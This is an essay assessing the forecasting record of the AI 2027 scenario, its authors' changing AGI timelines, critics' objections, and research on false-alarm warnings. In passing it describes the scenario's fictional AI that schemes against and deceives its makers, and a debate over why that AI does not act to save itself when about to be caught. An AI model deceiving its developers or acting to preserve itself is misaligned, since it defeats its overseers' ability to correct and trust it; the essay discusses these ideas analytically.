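In *AI 2027*, rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027, and at 75% they become 28, which moves it to August 2027. At either pace, someone who believed *AI 2027* completely would have been wrong by less than a year about when this stage began. The authors expected a longer delay because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow down.

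Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Respondents also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd found that most forecasters have predicted slower progress than occurred on several other measures. Whether *AI 2027* was more accurate than a typical forecast therefore depends on the measure.

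*MIT Technology Review* published its own check of the scenario in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), the magazine found the scenario largely correct on coding, hacking, data-centre spending and AI's worldwide power use. The scenario was too cautious about how much AI companies would earn. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, earns $35 billion in 2026, and Anthropic had almost reached that figure by October. Until a few weeks before the magazine's check, Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 testable claims from the story, had estimated real progress at about 70% of the predicted pace.

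The magazine was much less impressed by the predictions about society. The stock market had not risen 30% in 2026, and there had been no 10,000-person protest march against AI in Washington. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, added that the promised productivity gains had yet to appear.

These misses deserve less weight than the headline suggests. The protest is a colourful detail, and people did oppose AI in another way, with measures against data centres doing well in the midterm elections. Kokotajlo and colleagues also made few predictions about society for the end of 2026. Besides the protest and the rise in share prices, they mainly predicted that AI would have taken some jobs and created others, that the job market for junior software engineers would be in turmoil, and that many people would fear for their own jobs. Kokotajlo's 2021 story,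 which made more claims about society and got many of them wrong, is better evidence that he is weaker on this subject.

The successful predictions also cover the part of the story that was easier to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast up to the end of 2026 was "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it mostly extended existing trends. The theft of the model, the scheming AI and both endings come later. Accurate forecasts of revenue and coding ability make the authors more credible, but they are weak evidence that an AI will deceive its makers or that a committee will vote to keep using it.

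### The forecast moves to 2030 and back

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median forecasts of when AGI will arrive, going back several years. They define AGI as AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
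| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's dates moved much further than Kokotajlo's. In 2021 he distrusted early dates because he suspected that people who choose to work on AI are biased towards them. In less than four years he made his median almost 30 years earlier, partly because AI did better on tests than he had expected. During 2025 both men moved their dates later. In August 2026 they reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

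On 10 November 2026 the forecast returned to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, in the sense used in the table, would arrive before 2028.

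Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI's contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They concluded that their model had been wrong and started looking for the error.

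They also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because some of the methods use Anthropic's own figures or its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. That trial used older models, and METR later struggled to find enough programmers willing to work without AI. Other forecasters are less convinced. *MIT Technology Review* cites a Forecasting Research Institute estimate of a 26% chance that automated research will drive a "fast year" of AI progress by the end of 2027.

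It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes. But anyone who planned around the most recent forecast would have changed their plans twice in two years, so the range of dates is more useful than the median.

### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science", while the linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction". It is written as fiction, but much of its content can be checked. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it takes this form because people often said that an AI takeover could happen, but few worked through what it would look like.

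The team also invited sceptics to bet against its scenario. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, bet that it would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense only if he is at least 89% confident. The judges will decide in April 2028.

Marcus's complaint has more force when applied to the calculations behind the story. One reader, Peter Johnson, showed that part of the forecasting model assumed such rapid acceleration that almost any starting point led to AGI within a few years, even "a sloth with an abacus". The authors replied that nobody should apply the model to such a starting point, and that they had relied more on another method. But they admitted they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made its influence clearer. This flaw and the faulty graph bear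 out the charge that some of the numbers looked more scientific than they were.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity but expect its effects to take decades. The lack of a productivity boom by late 2026 supports their view. The policy analyst Anton Leicht made the related objection that AI companies will have to deploy their products successfully to keep investors funding ever larger systems.

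The authors reply that the decisive stage happens inside the companies, before most of society has adopted anything. That stage might last only a year, and private demonstrations could keep investors happy for that long. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion without having released a product. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms is therefore not evidence against their central claim. METR's estimate that research at Anthropic has sped up supports that claim, though outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

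The software entrepreneur Steve Newman thinks that research itself will run into bottlenecks. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If 99% of research became 1,000 times faster and the rest did not change, research as a whole would become only about 91 times faster. Newman calculates that the forecast needs a speed-up of around 250 times. A speed-up that large is impossible if even 0.4% of the work stays at its old speed.

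In reply, the authors endorse AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that once AI is better than the best people at every part of research, no part remains that only slow humans can do. Greenblatt accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck, and thinks critics should argue about that directly. So far, nobody has had an AI good enough to settle the question.

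Other reviewers found the plot too smooth. A writer called Yitzi published an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The authors agreed that something like this could happen, and gave such shocks as one reason their medians were later than 2027. They thought each shock was too unlikely to include in their story, but that at least one would probably happen.

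Max Harms, another reviewer, doubted that a single American company would pull ahead. The authors answered that during an intelligence explosion even a small lead would become a large gap in ability. Harms was right at least about 2025, when the leading companies stayed within about two months of each other.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why Agent-4 does nothing to save itself in the hopeful ending when the company is about to catch it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it before publication but did not change the story because he saw a few possible explanations, such as Agent-4 being very good at research but bad at office politics. He added that readers could count the objection against the ending's plausibility.

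eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports a fear that dramatic dates like those in *AI 2027* could make people fatalistic. That is plausible, because Americans became more doubtful that their political activity could help prevent nuclear war after *The Day After* aired. But no survey has measured distress or fatalism among readers of *AI 2027*. Many people encountered the story only through the press, including a *Daily Mirror* article that promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". Its second ending was written to show a more hopeful outcome, but people who saw only the headline would not have known about it.

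### Whether missed dates weaken later warnings

If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, people may take the next warning less seriously. Researchers who study weather warnings call this the cry-wolf effect, and they disagree about how large it is.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that where the share of recent warnings not followed by a tornado was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more. This is probably because fewer people took shelter, but casualty records do not show what people thought of the warnings.

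JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. The actual false alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they said they would take protective action. People may act differently in a real storm than they say they would in a survey.

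Including probabilities in warnings may do more good than trying to avoid every false alarm. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide, over many imaginary nights, whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice they were given. Adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions.

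Someone in a tornado zone hears many warnings and learns within an hour whether each was right, whereas AI forecasters have given few dates, and it takes years to learn whether those were right. A missed date does not show that the danger is imaginary, because the event may just be late. However, that makes it easy for a forecaster to keep postponing the date and never admit a mistake.

Even warnings that give accurate odds will often look like false alarms. Wennerberg quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 put the odds at "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, through death, enslavement or related disasters such as wars. If he gave five such warnings about unrelated dangers, each with accurate odds, on average four of the disasters would not happen, and people who remembered the warnings but not the odds could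 conclude that he had a poor record.

People also dismiss these warnings for reasons other than missed dates. Wennerberg describes asking, at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why opponents of data centres and people who fear extinction have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx objects that apocalyptic stories advertise AI companies' products and draw attention away from ordinary harms, and a more accurate date would not answer that objection.

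If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2028, newspapers will probably report that *AI 2027* was wrong again, although the November forecast gave that outcome a 35–65% chance.
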